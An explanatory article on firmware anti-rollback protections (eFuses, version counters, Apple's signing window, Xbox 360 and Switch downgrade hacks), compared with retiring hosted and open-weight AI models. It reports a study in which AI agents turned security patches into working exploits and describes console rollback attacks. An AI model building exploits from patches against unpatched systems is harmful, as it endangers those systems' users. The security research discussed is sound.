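# Anti-rollback fuses, signing windows and forced updates, compared with the retirement of AI models

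## Old versions, known flaws and four ways to retire a version

Firmware is the software that a device runs from the moment it starts up. The maker of a console or phone writes and signs it, and usually issues new versions for years after the sale to add features and fix security flaws. A fix protects only the devices that run the new version. Anyone who has the old version can keep it, or reinstall it after updating, and the flaw can still be exploited on that device. This person is sometimes the owner, who wants to run software that the maker forbids, and sometimes a thief or a remote attacker.

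Retiring a version means taking away people's ability to run it, or making it much less useful to them. AI companies face the same problem as console and phone makers, because models can have flaws too, such as a model jailbreak (an input that makes the model give output its provider meant to prevent). Most commercial models are hosted, which means the provider runs the model on its own computers, customers send requests, and nobody else has a copy. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, and has no control over the copies afterwards. Consoles and phones fall between these two cases, because the user holds the copy but the maker designed the hardware that checks whether it may run.

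### What a patch gives away

Once a maker ships a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions, and the code that changed is often where the flaw was. Finding a flaw this way used to take a skilled person days or weeks, and AI agents now do part of the work in hours.

Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, tested three agents on 100 pairs of compiled programs from widely used open-source projects. Each pair consisted of a version with a real flaw and its repaired successor, and the agents received neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. The strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, found an input that triggered the flaw in 88 cases. In 20 of them it went on to build a working exploit, which read a secret from a separate machine running the old program. The average task took about two hours and cost $28. On a subset of 20 tasks, withholding the repaired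 version reduced the agent's exploits from five to two. That subset is small, and the tests used old flaws with the models' safeguards disabled, so the results show what the agents can do in a laboratory, not how often attackers succeed. Attackers are evidently trying, since Google reported in November 2026 that an AI framework had turned security patches into exploits with no human in the loop (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

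Users update slowly. Wijayadi and colleagues cite an earlier measurement showing that almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in web encryption, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most visited were still vulnerable.

### Why the old version still passes the checks

Code signing protects devices against tampered software, but not against old versions with known flaws. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. Each device carries the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. If anyone alters the software, the check fails.

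Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how the checks run in a chain. When an iPhone starts, the processor first runs the boot ROM, code built into the chip during manufacture that no update can replace. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify the next program, the bootloader iBoot. iBoot then verifies and runs the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the phone cannot load or verify iBoot, start-up stops and the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it.

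All this establishes that Apple produced the software, but not that Apple still wants anyone to run it. An old version remains genuine even when it has a known flaw. *Not To Be Trusted*, an account of an attack on a Xiaomi phone, explains that a signature provides authenticity but not freshness. The chip company MediaTek had already repaired the component that the researchers attacked, so the researchers supplied the earlier, flawed copy. The phone loaded it because the signature was valid and nothing on the phone checked the component's age.

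*Spill the TeA*, a study by Busch, Mao and Payer, found more such lapses in trusted applications, the small signed programs that handle PINs, fingerprints and encryption keys in a protected part of a phone's processor. The researchers collected 35,541 of these programs from 1,330 firmware images across the five most common phone brands and identified 37 flaws. They counted 2,582 cases in which a phone's protections did not block an old version with one of these flaws, including 265 on the latest firmware. Samsung told them that it applies rollback prevention to models released after the Galaxy S22 and could not extend it to the older phones they had reported.

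### Rollback and staying put

Rollback, or downgrading, means installing an older version over a newer one. Staying put means keeping the installed version and refusing newer ones. Both leave a person with old firmware, but a lock that stops one may not stop the other.

Suppose version 1 of a phone's firmware has a flaw and version 2 fixes it. Each phone stores the lowest version it will accept, and installing version 2 raises that number from 1 to 2. If Ana updates and then tries to reinstall version 1, her phone rejects it. Ben never updates, so the number on his phone is still 1 and the phone keeps running the flawed version.

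Engineers who design update systems also treat the two separately. The Update Framework's *Security*, part of the documentation of a widely used design for secure updating, lists rollback attacks apart from "indefinite freeze attacks", in which an attacker keeps presenting files that a computer has already seen, so that its user never learns of newer ones. The framework prevents rollback by never accepting anything older than what came before. It counters freezing with trust that expires unless someone renews it, and with software that can recognise when there may be updates it could not fetch. Such a warning helps the victim of an attack but does little about Ben, who knows about version 2 and does not want it.

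Rollback can also threaten a phone whose owner keeps it up to date. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker who breaks into such a phone but would lose access at the next restart. The attacker installs an older, less secure version of Android, restarts into it, and uses one of its flaws to gain permanent access. They can then turn off updates.

### The anti-rollback rule

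The usual remedy for rollback is to give each release a security version number and to store a minimum in the device. If *s* is the number in the release and *m* is the stored minimum, the rule is:

**Accept the software only if its signature is valid and *s* ≥ *m*.**

The number has to be in the signed part of the software, or an attacker could edit it. According to NVIDIA's *Ratchet Constraints*, the company's chips abort start-up and begin a recovery procedure if *s* is below *m*. Otherwise, start-up continues, and if *s* is higher than *m*, NVIDIA recommends raising *m* to match.

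A security version number is separate from the version name that customers see. A maker can ship several releases with new features under the same security number and increase it only after fixing a flaw serious enough to justify blocking older releases. The maker can also return to old firmware, because the rule constrains everyone except the holder of the signing key. MITRE's *MID-030*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices, notes that a vendor can repackage old firmware under a new number and distribute it again.

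A new release can have a higher security version number without raising the minimum the device accepts. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside server chips, gives an example in which a release has security version 10 while the minimum is 7. A device running version 10 would reject version 6 but accept versions 7, 8 and 9, so anyone able to deliver signed firmware to it could still install those versions, along with any flaws that version 10 fixed. Releasing the fix does not retire the three older versions, which the device rejects only once the operator raises the minimum to 10.

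Raising the minimum version immediately is risky because new firmware can be faulty too, and raising the minimum prevents a return to the old version. MITRE compares two policies. In the first, a device raises the minimum automatically as soon as the new version has loaded and passed its checks. This gives attackers no time to restore the old version, but users are stuck with the new one if it turns out to be bad. In the second, the device waits for a signed command from a management service that has seen the new version run without trouble. Until the command arrives, both users and attackers can restore the old version, and attackers may also try to block the command. The Caliptra specification uses the automatic policy for the chip's core firmware and lets the makers of other components request a minimum separately.

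### Counting with fuses

A stored minimum version offers little protection if an attacker can lower it. Many chips therefore keep it in eFuses, which are bits that the chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

Burnt fuses cannot be reset, which makes ordinary binary unsuitable for counting with them. Going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) would mean resetting three bits, and burning only the fourth bit would give 1111, which is 15. Designers instead use the number of burnt fuses as the value, so seven burnt fuses mean 7 and burning one more makes 8. A power cut while a fuse is being burnt cannot reduce the count, and the device can finish the job at the next start.

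A counter that burns one fuse per step has little capacity. Thirty-two fuses allow only 32 steps, whereas 32 bits read as a binary number can represent more than four billion values. The Caliptra specification recommends storing each bit three times in some of its counters to survive faulty fuses, which would leave room for only ten steps in the same space. Microchip, another chip company, documents a counter with 256 fuses. When the fuses run out, the device still enforces the last minimum version, but its maker can no longer use the counter to retire anything newer. Makers therefore ration the fuses, and the Xbox 360 and the Nintendo Switch show two ways to use them.

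Burned fuses are permanent, so if a release raises the minimum version number by mistake, nobody can lower it again, and the maker has to issue another release with a number high enough to pass. An attacker who could burn fuses at will could make a device reject all its firmware. Caliptra therefore allows only its unchangeable start-up code to burn them, and only on a command from signed software.

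Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* requires rollback protection and "tamper-evident storage" for the minimum version, but it doesn't require fuses. Many phones keep the minimum version for trusted applications in rewritable memory that accepts only authenticated messages. This avoids the shortage of fuses, but the protection then depends on keeping a key secret.

Busch and colleagues also found a drawback they did not expect. Makers tend to raise a counter after a serious flaw, so attackers can use the increase to identify the component that had one. If a maker raises the counter on one device model but leaves the same component unprotected on others, the owners of those other models may be worse off.

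### Four ways to retire a version

A counter in the device is one of four methods, and they differ most in whether they reach people like Ben.

| Method | Where the check sits | When it runs | Who controls it | Does it reach people who stay put? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the device | In the device's start-up or installation code | At start-up, at installation, or both | The maker, through signed releases | No |
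| Permission from a server | On the maker's server; the device verifies the reply | At each installation | The maker, day by day | No |
| Condition on an online service | On the service's servers | When a device connects, or at set intervals | The operator of the service | Only if they want the service |
| Switching off a hosted version | On the provider's servers | At each request | The provider | Yes |

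The counter works without a network, even after the company that set it is gone. But raising the minimum to 10 blocks every release below 10, including harmless ones.

Server permission is more flexible, because the maker can stop authorising a version today and resume tomorrow. The best-known case is Apple's signing window, the period in which its server will authorise installation of a given iOS version. A server can also block flawed versions that a counter would accept. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, describes a device that has been offline for a long time. If the device runs version 1 and the newest is version 3, an attacker can offer version 2, which has a known flaw, and the counter will accept it because it is newer than version 1. Where the attacker is the user, the IETF suggests online confirmation, for example from a trusted source of the current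 time. The method's weakness is that a user who can save an old authorisation and present it again later can still install a version the server no longer authorises.

A vendor can let an old version keep running but deny it an online service that its user wants. *How Azure Sphere prevents rollback attacks* (PennyO, 2020) describes how Microsoft combined this method with fuses in Azure Sphere, its platform for internet-connected devices. Every 24 hours, each device has to send an attestation, a statement about its software signed with a key built into its chip. The statement includes a nonce, a number used once, so that an old statement can't be reused. If the software is genuine but Microsoft no longer trusts it, the device receives a certificate that only lets it fetch an update. Microsoft can withdraw trust from a single release this way, and it burns a fuse only when it wants to block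 every release before a certain point. This method doesn't affect a device that never needs the service.

Switching off a hosted version is the simplest of the four methods, since the user has no copy to keep or reinstall. OpenAI, for instance, offers developers dated versions of its models and publishes their shutdown dates. After a version's shutdown date, every request for it fails. This method needs no fuses or signatures, but it works only if the provider has never given out a copy.

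All four methods move people from an older version to a newer one, so they help only against flaws that the newer version fixes. An attacker who cannot load old software can still look for an unknown flaw in the current release, which Busch and colleagues consider harder but still possible. A flaw in the boot ROM is worse, because no update can replace that code. Similarly, shutting down an old hosted model does not stop a jailbreak that also works on its successor.

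## Fuses that count versions: the Xbox 360 and the Nintendo Switch

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in 2005 and by 2007 was using fuses to count its updates. Nintendo uses the same technique on the Switch and raised the count again in 2026. Most public knowledge of both systems comes from hobbyists who studied them to run homebrew, software written for a console without its maker's approval. On both consoles, people bypassed the fuses by attacking the code that reads them, or the data that this code compares with them, rather than the fuses themselves.

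### What the Xbox 360 keeps in its fuses

The Xbox 360's processor has 768 eFuses in twelve lines of 64. *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, from Free60, a hobbyist project that runs Linux on the console, explains what they hold.

| Lines | What they hold | When the console or factory burns them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Whether this is a shop model or a developer's model; a lock on the processor's debugging port | At the factory |
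| 2 | The bootloader counter | When an update replaces the bootloader, which is rare |
| 3 to 6 | The CPU key, a secret number unique to each console | At the first start |
| 7 to 11 | The update counter | At each system update from version 4598 on |

The update counter has 320 fuses. Free60's example console has had four counted updates and has 16 burnt fuses in these lines, so each update burns four fuses and the counter has room for about 80 updates. Free60 doesn't explain why each update burns four. The extra fuses may protect against faulty ones, like the threefold storage that the Caliptra specification recommends.

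According to Free60, Microsoft first planned to burn a step only when an update fixed a critical flaw, but then decided to burn one with every update. There were enough steps to do this, since the console had eighty. As a result, an owner could not go back even one version, even if the older version was not dangerous.

Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* describes how the console uses the two counters. The boot ROM verifies and starts a bootloader, which checks its own version number against fuse line 2. A later program reads lines 7 to 11 and compares them with a number stored alongside the installed update. If they don't match, the console stops and shows red lights.

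Microsoft protected the two version numbers differently, and this later determined which counter attackers could bypass. The bootloader's number is in code that Microsoft signs, so nobody else can change it. The update's number is in an unsigned part of the update, protected only by encryption with the console's CPU key. Anyone who learns that key can edit the number to match the fuses and then start an old version. Free60's *Timing Attack* quotes a hobbyist called arnezami, who explained that the key lets its holder choose which of Microsoft's versions to run, but not alter any of them.

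### Two versions worth going back to

Owners wanted to return to older system software because of a flaw in its hypervisor, a small program that has full control of the console and prevents games from running code Microsoft has not signed. 360-HQ's *Xbox360 Hypervisor Vulnerability* (2007) reproduces the advisory in which an anonymous hacker disclosed the flaw. Games request services from the hypervisor by number. The hypervisor checked only half of each number but used the whole number, so an unexpected value in the unchecked half could make the hypervisor run unsigned code.

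Microsoft introduced the flaw on 31 October 2006 with version 4532. The hacker had a working demonstration by 16 November. Version 4548, released on 30 November, still contained the flaw. The hacker first tried to contact Microsoft on 15 December and gave it full details on 3 January 2007. Microsoft released the fix, version 4552, six days later, and the advisory appeared on 28 February.

Versions before 4532 did not have the flaw, so an owner who had updated and now wanted to run Linux needed either 4532 or 4548.

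The update fuses stopped owners from returning to earlier software. Free60's page on the fuses dates the first burn to version 4598, but its page on the timing attack treats consoles on 4552 as locked too, so the January fix may already have burned one. The hacker's advisory recommended removing a resistor from the circuit board, apparently because the console could not burn fuses without it. Another hobbyist, tmbinc, pointed out that the console checks the fuses and not the resistor, so the next update might leave the console unable to start because a fuse was unburnt. The owner would then have to restore a saved copy of the earlier software.

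### Guessing a secret one byte at a time

Later in 2007, arnezami and other hobbyists found a way to roll back consoles whose fuses had already burned. An Xbox 360 stores each update as a set of changes to the launch version, 1888. The launch version has its own number, usually zero, which the console compares with the update fuses. If the hobbyists could raise this number to match the fuses, the console would start version 1888, and they could then install 4532 or 4548 over it.

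The console protected the block of data containing the number with a 16-byte check value. Any change to the block required a new check value, which the attackers had to guess because they did not have the key needed to calculate it.

The bootloader made this feasible by comparing the two values byte by byte and stopping at the first difference. A guess with the right first byte therefore took slightly longer to fail than one with the wrong first byte. Free60 puts the difference at about 2,200 microseconds, which simple equipment can measure. The attackers could find the first byte by picking the guess that took longest, keep it, and repeat the process for the next byte.

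Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing them separately takes at most

**16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts,**

and about half as many on average. If the console had revealed only whether the whole value was right, the number of possibilities would have been

**256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸.**

Each attempt took about two seconds, because the equipment had to write the guess into the console's storage and restart the console. At that speed, 2,048 attempts take 68 minutes, and Free60 reports that an attack normally took about 70. Guessing the whole check value at once would have taken around 10³¹ years on average. The value was long enough, so the weakness was entirely in how the bootloader compared it.

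An owner had to do this only once, because the hypervisor flaw in versions 4532 and 4548 gave access to the CPU key. With the key, the owner could install Microsoft's newest update, edit the number in an older one to match the fuses, and move between versions at will. New versions still burned update fuses, but the fuses no longer stopped anyone who had the key from installing older ones.

### The bootloader counter

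Arnezami at first believed that Microsoft could not fix this on consoles it had already sold. A new bootloader with a better comparison would not help, because an owner could reinstall the old one, which still had a valid signature. Tmbinc replied that Microsoft could burn a fuse in line 2, after which the console would refuse the old bootloader. Arnezami agreed after realising that Microsoft's signature seemed to cover the bootloader's number, so even an owner with the CPU key would be unable to change that number.

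Microsoft did not take this step immediately. According to Free60, as of 7 December 2007 Microsoft's autumn update had left the bootloader unchanged, and the timing attack still worked on older consoles. The Falcon, a newer hardware model, came from the factory with a corrected bootloader.

By 2009 hobbyists had found another way to run version 4532, described in Free60's account of the JTAG hack. They used a mode left over from manufacturing, in which the console did not require software prepared for that unit. Originally this mode could start only the launch version, which was of no use to them. From bootloader version 1920 on, Microsoft made the console apply an update in this mode as well, and the console did so no matter how many update fuses had burned.

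Newer consoles did not accept bootloader 1920, and the hobbyists could not decrypt the program that the newer bootloader started next. They compared the newer bootloader with version 1920 and found that the only change was the fix for the timing attack. They guessed what the same change would look like in the next program, applied it to the old version of that program, and produced a file that passed the console's check.

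The bootloader still had to pass the check against line 2, and Microsoft used this check in its summer 2009 update. Updated consoles refused the earlier bootloaders, so the hack no longer worked on them. According to Free60's page on the fuses, even owners who knew their CPU key could not reverse the update. The rarely used bootloader counter stopped the hack, which the update counter's 320 fuses had failed to do, because Microsoft's signature covered the number it checked.

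Some people later got past this check too by interfering with the hardware. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* explains that a researcher named GliGli discovered that an extremely short reset signal can make the processor carry out an instruction wrongly instead of restarting. If this happens while the console is comparing signatures, it can accept software it should reject. Team Xecuter, a group that made modification chips, used a similar pulse to disrupt the fuse check and load a bootloader that Microsoft had retired, even though the fuses still recorded the correct minimum version.

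These attacks required opening the console and soldering, and for years they were unreliable. Positive Labs describes one method as the only option for almost six years, and with it the console could take several minutes to start. An anti-rollback check that forces attackers to do this still provides some protection, since an ordinary owner is unlikely to try it and nobody can do it remotely.

### An exploit for the newest version

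In February 2025 a hacker called Grimdoomer released Bad Update, an exploit that made rollback unnecessary. According to Free60's *Bad Update Hack*, it runs unsigned code on any Xbox 360 model with version 17559, using software alone. Microsoft released that version in November 2019, and it was still the latest in October 2025. The fuses could not stop the exploit because the flaw was in the current version, not an older one.

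*Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, Grimdoomer's own account on icode4.coffee, describes how hard such a flaw was to find. Grimdoomer considers the hypervisor one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has written, with only one earlier software flaw, and had searched it without success nearly 15 years before. Grimdoomer tried again after seven years of professional security work. By then the hypervisor offered other software 120 services, up from 65, but Grimdoomer spent several days looking through them again and found nothing exploitable.

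Microsoft's version counting did not cover the small signed programs contained in many system updates. The hypervisor runs these programs on request, for example to update a security file. They typically do not check the system version, so a console will run even one from an old update. Grimdoomer downloaded about 85 update packages, found around 25 of these programs, and identified one that an attacker who can tamper with the console's encrypted memory might be able to exploit.

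The encryption has a weakness that, like the 2007 timing attack, lets an attacker guess a much smaller number instead of breaking the cipher. The console mixes in a changing value to make the same data look different each time it is in memory, but this value is only 10 bits long. An attacker can try all 1,024 possibilities in seconds or minutes.

### How the Switch checks its count

Some fuses in the Switch's NVIDIA chip hold keys and factory settings, and others are free for the console's maker to use. Nintendo uses some of the free ones to count versions. According to *Fuses*, a page on the hobbyist wiki Switchbrew, each time the console starts, the first bootloader compares the number of burnt fuses with the number required by that bootloader, which is part of the firmware and changes with it.

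- If the numbers match, the console starts normally.
- If too many fuses are burnt, the bootloader stops immediately. This is what an updated console does when somebody installs an older version from before the last increase.
- If too few are burnt, the bootloader burns the missing ones and restarts the console. It then checks again, and stops if the count is still wrong.

Hobbyists disagree about what happens when a console has too few burnt fuses. Switchbrew and JonLuca (2018), in *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*, describe the console burning the missing fuses and carrying on. sthetix, in *FuseCheck*, the documentation for a tool that reads a console's fuses, warns that the console will show a black screen. Switchbrew must be right about normal operation, because a console always has too few burnt fuses just after an update that raises the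 count, and a black screen at that point would disable every Switch that installed one. sthetix's warning may fit a damaged console, since one that failed to burn the missing fuses would stop at the next check.

The Switch follows the automatic policy that MITRE describes and applies it as soon as the new bootloader first runs, so the owner cannot go back to the older version even if the new operating system fails to start.

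### Which rollbacks remain possible

Nintendo doesn't burn a fuse for every version. The table gives part of the list, with the first eight rows from Switchbrew and the next two from sthetix.

| Firmware version | Burnt fuses it expects |
|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 1 |
| 2.0.0 to 2.3.0 | 2 |
| 3.0.0 | 3 |
| 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 | 4 |
| 6.2.0 | 8 |
| 7.0.0 to 8.0.1 | 9 |
| 8.1.0 | 10 |
| 17.0.0 to 18.1.0 | 19 |
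| 20.0.0 to 20.5.0 | 21 |
| 21.0.0 and 21.0.1 | 22 |
| 22.0.0 | Higher again, presumably 23 |

The last row is based on Switchbrew's *22.0.0*, which records that the update of 17 March 2026 changed the fuses but does not give the new number. Every earlier increase was by one. Switchbrew's *22.5.0* lists no further change to the fuses in June 2026, although that update revised a separate anti-downgrade list in the software that loads programs. Nintendo released the newest version, 23.5.0, on 9 November 2026, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 and Switch system updates version 23.5.0 now available* (2026).

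The fuses allow a rollback between any two versions in the same row. A console on 8.0.1 can return to 7.0.0, but one on 8.1.0 cannot return to 8.0.1, even though those version numbers are closer. The row from 17.0.0 to 18.1.0 covers releases from October 2023 to June 2024. If Nintendo fixed a flaw during those months, the fuses would not stop someone from bringing it back by installing 17.0.0 over 18.1.0.

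Nintendo accepts this gap in return for a counter that lasts longer. JonLuca estimates that the Switch has room for 32 steps. Switchbrew lists 78 versions up to 21.0.1, so Nintendo would have run out long ago if every release had used a step. If 22.0.0 took the count to 23, nine steps were left. Sthetix expects more steps to be available, because the console has a second group of fuses for the same purpose.

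Nintendo also exempts its developers from nearly all of this. Since 3.0.0, the versions for development consoles have expected only one burnt fuse, so a studio can test a game on an old version and then go back to a new one.

### The flaw that came before the check

The Switch's fuse check works only if the bootloader runs. In April 2018 hackers published an exploit for the boot ROM, which runs before the bootloader. The boot ROM has a recovery mode that accepts requests from a computer over USB, but it did not properly limit how much data a request could make it copy. An oversized request could overwrite memory the boot ROM was using and make it run the sender's code.

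That code could then start the Switch's operating system without the official bootloader, so nothing compared the firmware version with the fuses. The signature checks begin in the boot ROM, so they no longer protected the console either. An owner could run any version of the firmware, modified or not, regardless of how many fuses had been burnt.

JonLuca estimated that about 15 million consoles were vulnerable. Nintendo could not repair them with an update, but it could repair any that owners sent in, and it could fix the consoles it had not yet made. The boot ROM's code is permanent, but when it starts, it applies small corrections that the factory stored in another set of fuses. Switchbrew found that later consoles had a new correction that limits each request to 255 bytes. A Switch bought after about August 2018 probably has either this correction or a newer chip.

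### How homebrew users avoided the fuses

Owners of repaired consoles needed a flaw in the firmware itself, so the version they had mattered a great deal. A community FAQ that JonLuca quotes predicted that many consoles on 8.0.1 or below would become hackable to some degree, and referred readers to detailed advice on whether to update. It added that the newer hardware might still come with vulnerable firmware. A console that had sat unsold was worth more to hobbyists than the same model after an update, because each new version could fix the only flaw they could use.

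The fuses did not affect owners who stayed on the version they already had. Nintendo relied on convenience and its online services to get them to update. Nintendo explains that a console usually downloads the newest version automatically while it is online. Anyone who declines the update eventually loses online play. Nintendo released version 17.0.0 on 11 October 2023, and Switchbrew's *17.0.0* records that online play required it from 9 November, which gave players about four weeks to update.

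Owners of the vulnerable early consoles had more freedom, but many still took care not to burn fuses. The homebrew guide *Upgrading/Downgrading Manually With a PC* describes deliberately breaking the normal start-up so that the console always enters recovery mode. The official bootloader then never runs, so it never burns a fuse, and the owner can go back to an older version later. But the console cannot start unless another device sends it the code it needs. Other owners keep a modified copy of the system on a memory card and the official system in the console's own storage, and choose between them at start-up.

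These habits can leave a console with the wrong number of burnt fuses for its firmware. Sthetix wrote *FuseCheck* for owners who have been using modified software and want to know whether the official system will still start. If they have updated without burning fuses, starting the official system will burn the missing ones, and they will no longer be able to go back. If they have rolled back to a version that requires fewer burnt fuses than the console has, the official system will not start, although a modified one still will. The *Switch Unbrick Guide* gives a fuse mismatch as one reason a console may seem dead, and advises updating to the latest version. This works because the latest version requires at least as many burnt fuses as any earlier one.

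Owners were still doing rollbacks of this kind in 2026. GameBrew's *DowngradeFixer Switch* describes a tool, last updated in April 2026, for consoles that have gone from 21.0.0 back to 20.5.0. The fuse check would normally block this, since the expected fuse count is 21 for 20.5.0 and 22 for 21.0.0. The tool deletes a file that the newer version leaves behind and that causes problems on the older one. Even if an owner can bypass the fuses, the old version may not work properly with newer data.

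### Anti-rollback on Android phones

Some Android phones also have a counter for their bootloader. Android 13, which Google released in August 2022, raised the minimum bootloader version on the Pixel 6, Pixel 6 Pro and Pixel 6a. On its download page for Pixel software, Google warned that these phones could no longer start Android 12 after the update, and explained that it wanted to keep people from returning to a vulnerable bootloader.

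The same page described how a phone could become unusable. A Pixel has two slots for its system software. An update goes into the slot that is not in use, and the phone then switches to it. If the new software fails to start, the phone falls back to the other slot. After the Android 13 update, however, the other slot still held Android 12, whose bootloader the phone no longer accepted. If a developer then installed an experimental build that failed to start, the phone would fall back to Android 12 and be unable to start. Google advised developers to install Android 13 in both slots before experimenting.

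Owners who accepted the update and used the phone normally were unlikely to run into this. The people at risk were those who test software or install alternative versions of Android. A Switch with a fuse mismatch can usually be rescued by installing newer software, at least if it is an early model. The owner of a phone that has rejected its own bootloader has no such remedy, because the bootloader is the program that would normally accept the replacement.

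## Apple's signing window and the iPhone owners who saved signatures

Apple stops rollbacks on the iPhone with a server instead of fuses. Once the signing window for a version of iOS, the phone's operating system, has closed, the server no longer authorises new installations of that version. Owners soon got round this by saving the server's earlier replies and reusing them. Apple took more than ten years to make the saved replies nearly useless.

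### One installation, step by step

Apple's *Secure software updates* describes what happens when a phone installs a version of iOS:

1. The phone contacts Apple's authorisation server and sends a measurement, or fingerprint, of each part of the software, such as the bootloader, the kernel and the operating system image. The phone also sends the unique number of its main chip, called the ECID, and a nonce, which is a random number for this installation only.
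2. The server compares the measurements with those of the versions Apple currently permits. If it finds no match, it doesn't sign, and the installation fails.
3. If it finds a match, the server adds the ECID to the measurements, signs the result and sends it back.
4. Whenever the phone starts, it checks that the signature is Apple's and that it covers both the software in storage and the phone's own ECID.

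The ECID stops people from copying an authorised old version from one phone to another. The nonce is meant to stop an owner from saving the server's reply and presenting it again later.

The start-up check in step 4 doesn't involve the server, so a phone that already has an old version keeps running it after the window closes. But the signing window restricts reinstallation more than the Switch's fuses do. A Switch owner can reinstall the version they already have, while an iPhone owner whose phone needs a fresh copy of its software has to install a version that Apple still signs.

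Apple's signing server stops owners from choosing which later release to install, and Apple seems to have wanted this. Most makers only require new software to be no older than the software it replaces. According to saurik, in *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?*, Apple thought this rule too weak because it let people keep a device on an old version for years. The rule also let anyone with a long-unused phone update to any later release, including one with a flaw they wanted to use.

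### Closing, reopening and varying the window

Apple can change the list on its server at any time without touching a phone, and it can undo the change, which it could not do with a burnt fuse. On 8 July 2026 it stopped signing several old iOS versions for older iPhones and iPads, as Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads*. About a day later Mendes added that Apple had started signing them again. Most were the newest versions those devices could run, so until Apple resumed signing, many owners would have had nothing to install if their device needed restoring.

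Apple can also treat iPhone models differently. After releasing iOS 26 in September 2025, Apple kept signing iOS 18.7, but only older devices could use it. 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6.2, blocking iOS 26 downgrades* quotes Aaron Perris, who follows Apple's software releases, as saying that Apple provided no iOS 18.7 installation files for phones that could run iOS 26. This meant Apple could keep issuing security fixes to older phones without letting owners of newer ones downgrade from iOS 26.

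The price of this flexibility is that nobody can install iOS without a connection to Apple.

### Signatures for a device but not for an occasion

Most people who wanted old versions of iOS planned to jailbreak their phones, which removes Apple's restrictions on what software they can run. New versions usually fixed the flaws that jailbreaks relied on. Some app developers also wanted old versions to test their apps on.

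*Downgrading iOS* (iH8sn0w, 2012), a talk by a 17-year-old member of the jailbreak community, describes the early history. Apple signed each of the first two major versions of the iPhone's software, in 2007 and 2008, once for everybody, so owners could still install any old version. With the iPhone 3GS in 2009, Apple began to require additional signatures unique to each phone for about 17 files in an installation. Users called these signatures SHSH blobs. A blob is a block of data, and SHSH probably stands for "signature hash".

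An SHSH blob covered the file and the phone's ECID, but it included nothing that tied it to a particular day or installation. The ECID never changes, so an owner who saved a blob could use it for as long as the phone lasted, even after Apple stopped signing that version.

Jay Freeman, the developer known as saurik, turned saving signatures into a service. He ran Cydia, an app that owners of jailbroken iPhones used to find software, and set up a server that sat between their computers and Apple's. The server passed requests on to Apple, kept copies of the replies and could later send those copies in Apple's place. iTunes would then install the old version of the operating system as if Apple had just approved it.

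The server soon began to collect blobs before anyone needed them. Requesting a signature didn't oblige anyone to install anything, so whenever Apple released a version, Freeman's server requested blobs for every ECID it had on record. It eventually had tens of millions. The operation was easy to notice and block because a few machines were sending requests for a vast number of phones. Freeman had to stop the mass requests and changed Cydia so that each phone requested its own blobs and uploaded them.

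### How the nonce stops a replay

Apple responded in 2011 with iOS 5, which introduced the APTicket, a single signed list of fingerprints that replaced most of the separate blobs. Freeman estimates that this cut the number of signatures Apple's servers had to produce by a factor of 10 to 20. The APTicket also contained a nonce.

Suppose Ana's phone has the chip number 77. She installs version 1 while Apple still signs it, and saves the server's reply. Her phone generates the nonce 5802 for this installation. Months later, after updating to version 2, she wants version 1 back, but Apple no longer signs it. She uses a program that gives her phone the saved reply instead of a new one from Apple's server. This time her phone generates the nonce 3119.

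| What the phone checks | Reply without a nonce | Reply with a nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Did Apple sign it? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the measurements match version 1? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the chip number 77? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the nonce 3119? | No such check | No, it is 5802 |
| Result | Version 1 installs | The phone refuses |

Ana can't change 5802 to 3119, because changing the nonce would invalidate the signature. She can't get a new reply containing 3119 either, because Apple has stopped signing version 1. Her saved reply would work only if the phone happened to generate 5802 again.

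Real nonces are much longer than four digits. iH8sn0w described them as strings of 72 hexadecimal characters, each with 16 possible values, and calculated the chance of a match as one in

**16⁷² = 2²⁸⁸ ≈ 5 × 10⁸⁶.**

Saving more replies doesn't help against odds like these.

### Why people went on saving tickets

Freeman expected the APTicket to make the service obsolete, but users kept saving tickets because there were still ways to use them.

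The oldest phones had flaws that Apple couldn't repair. Their boot ROMs predated the APTicket and checked the first program against an ordinary SHSH blob, so an old version with a saved blob could still pass that check. Some boot ROMs also had a flaw that let users of an exploit called limera1n bypass every later check and install any version for which they had saved signatures.

Apple also made mistakes in the new checks. The iPhone Wiki's *APTicket* records one in several software versions for older, 32-bit devices. Devices running those versions rejected a ticket with the wrong nonce but accepted one with no nonce. The first public tool to exploit this appeared in April 2017 and let owners return to software they could jailbreak. The last jailbreak for a version that Apple was signing at the time of the jailbreak's release had come out more than 17 months earlier.

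The third route was to make the nonce predictable. The iPhone Wiki's *Nonce* explains that a phone calculates the nonce from another number, the seed. An owner who could set the seed could make the phone produce the same nonce each time and reuse a ticket saved for that nonce. The program futurerestore, which The iPhone Wiki's *futurerestore* dates to September 2016, automated installations with saved tickets. Setting the seed usually required a jailbreak, so this method mainly served people who already had one and wanted to move to another version without losing the jailbreak.

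Few users understood which tickets worked on which phones. Freeman discovered that every ticket Cydia itself had requested for iOS 6.0 to 6.1.2 was useless. Cydia's requests dated from the time of SHSH blobs and left out some of the files that an APTicket has to cover. The tickets had valid signatures and passed Freeman's checks, but a phone couldn't start with them. Nobody noticed for months, because few people had a reason to use an iOS 6 ticket, and those who tried and failed often assumed that they had made a mistake or that their tools needed an update.

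### More tickets, and the end of most rollbacks

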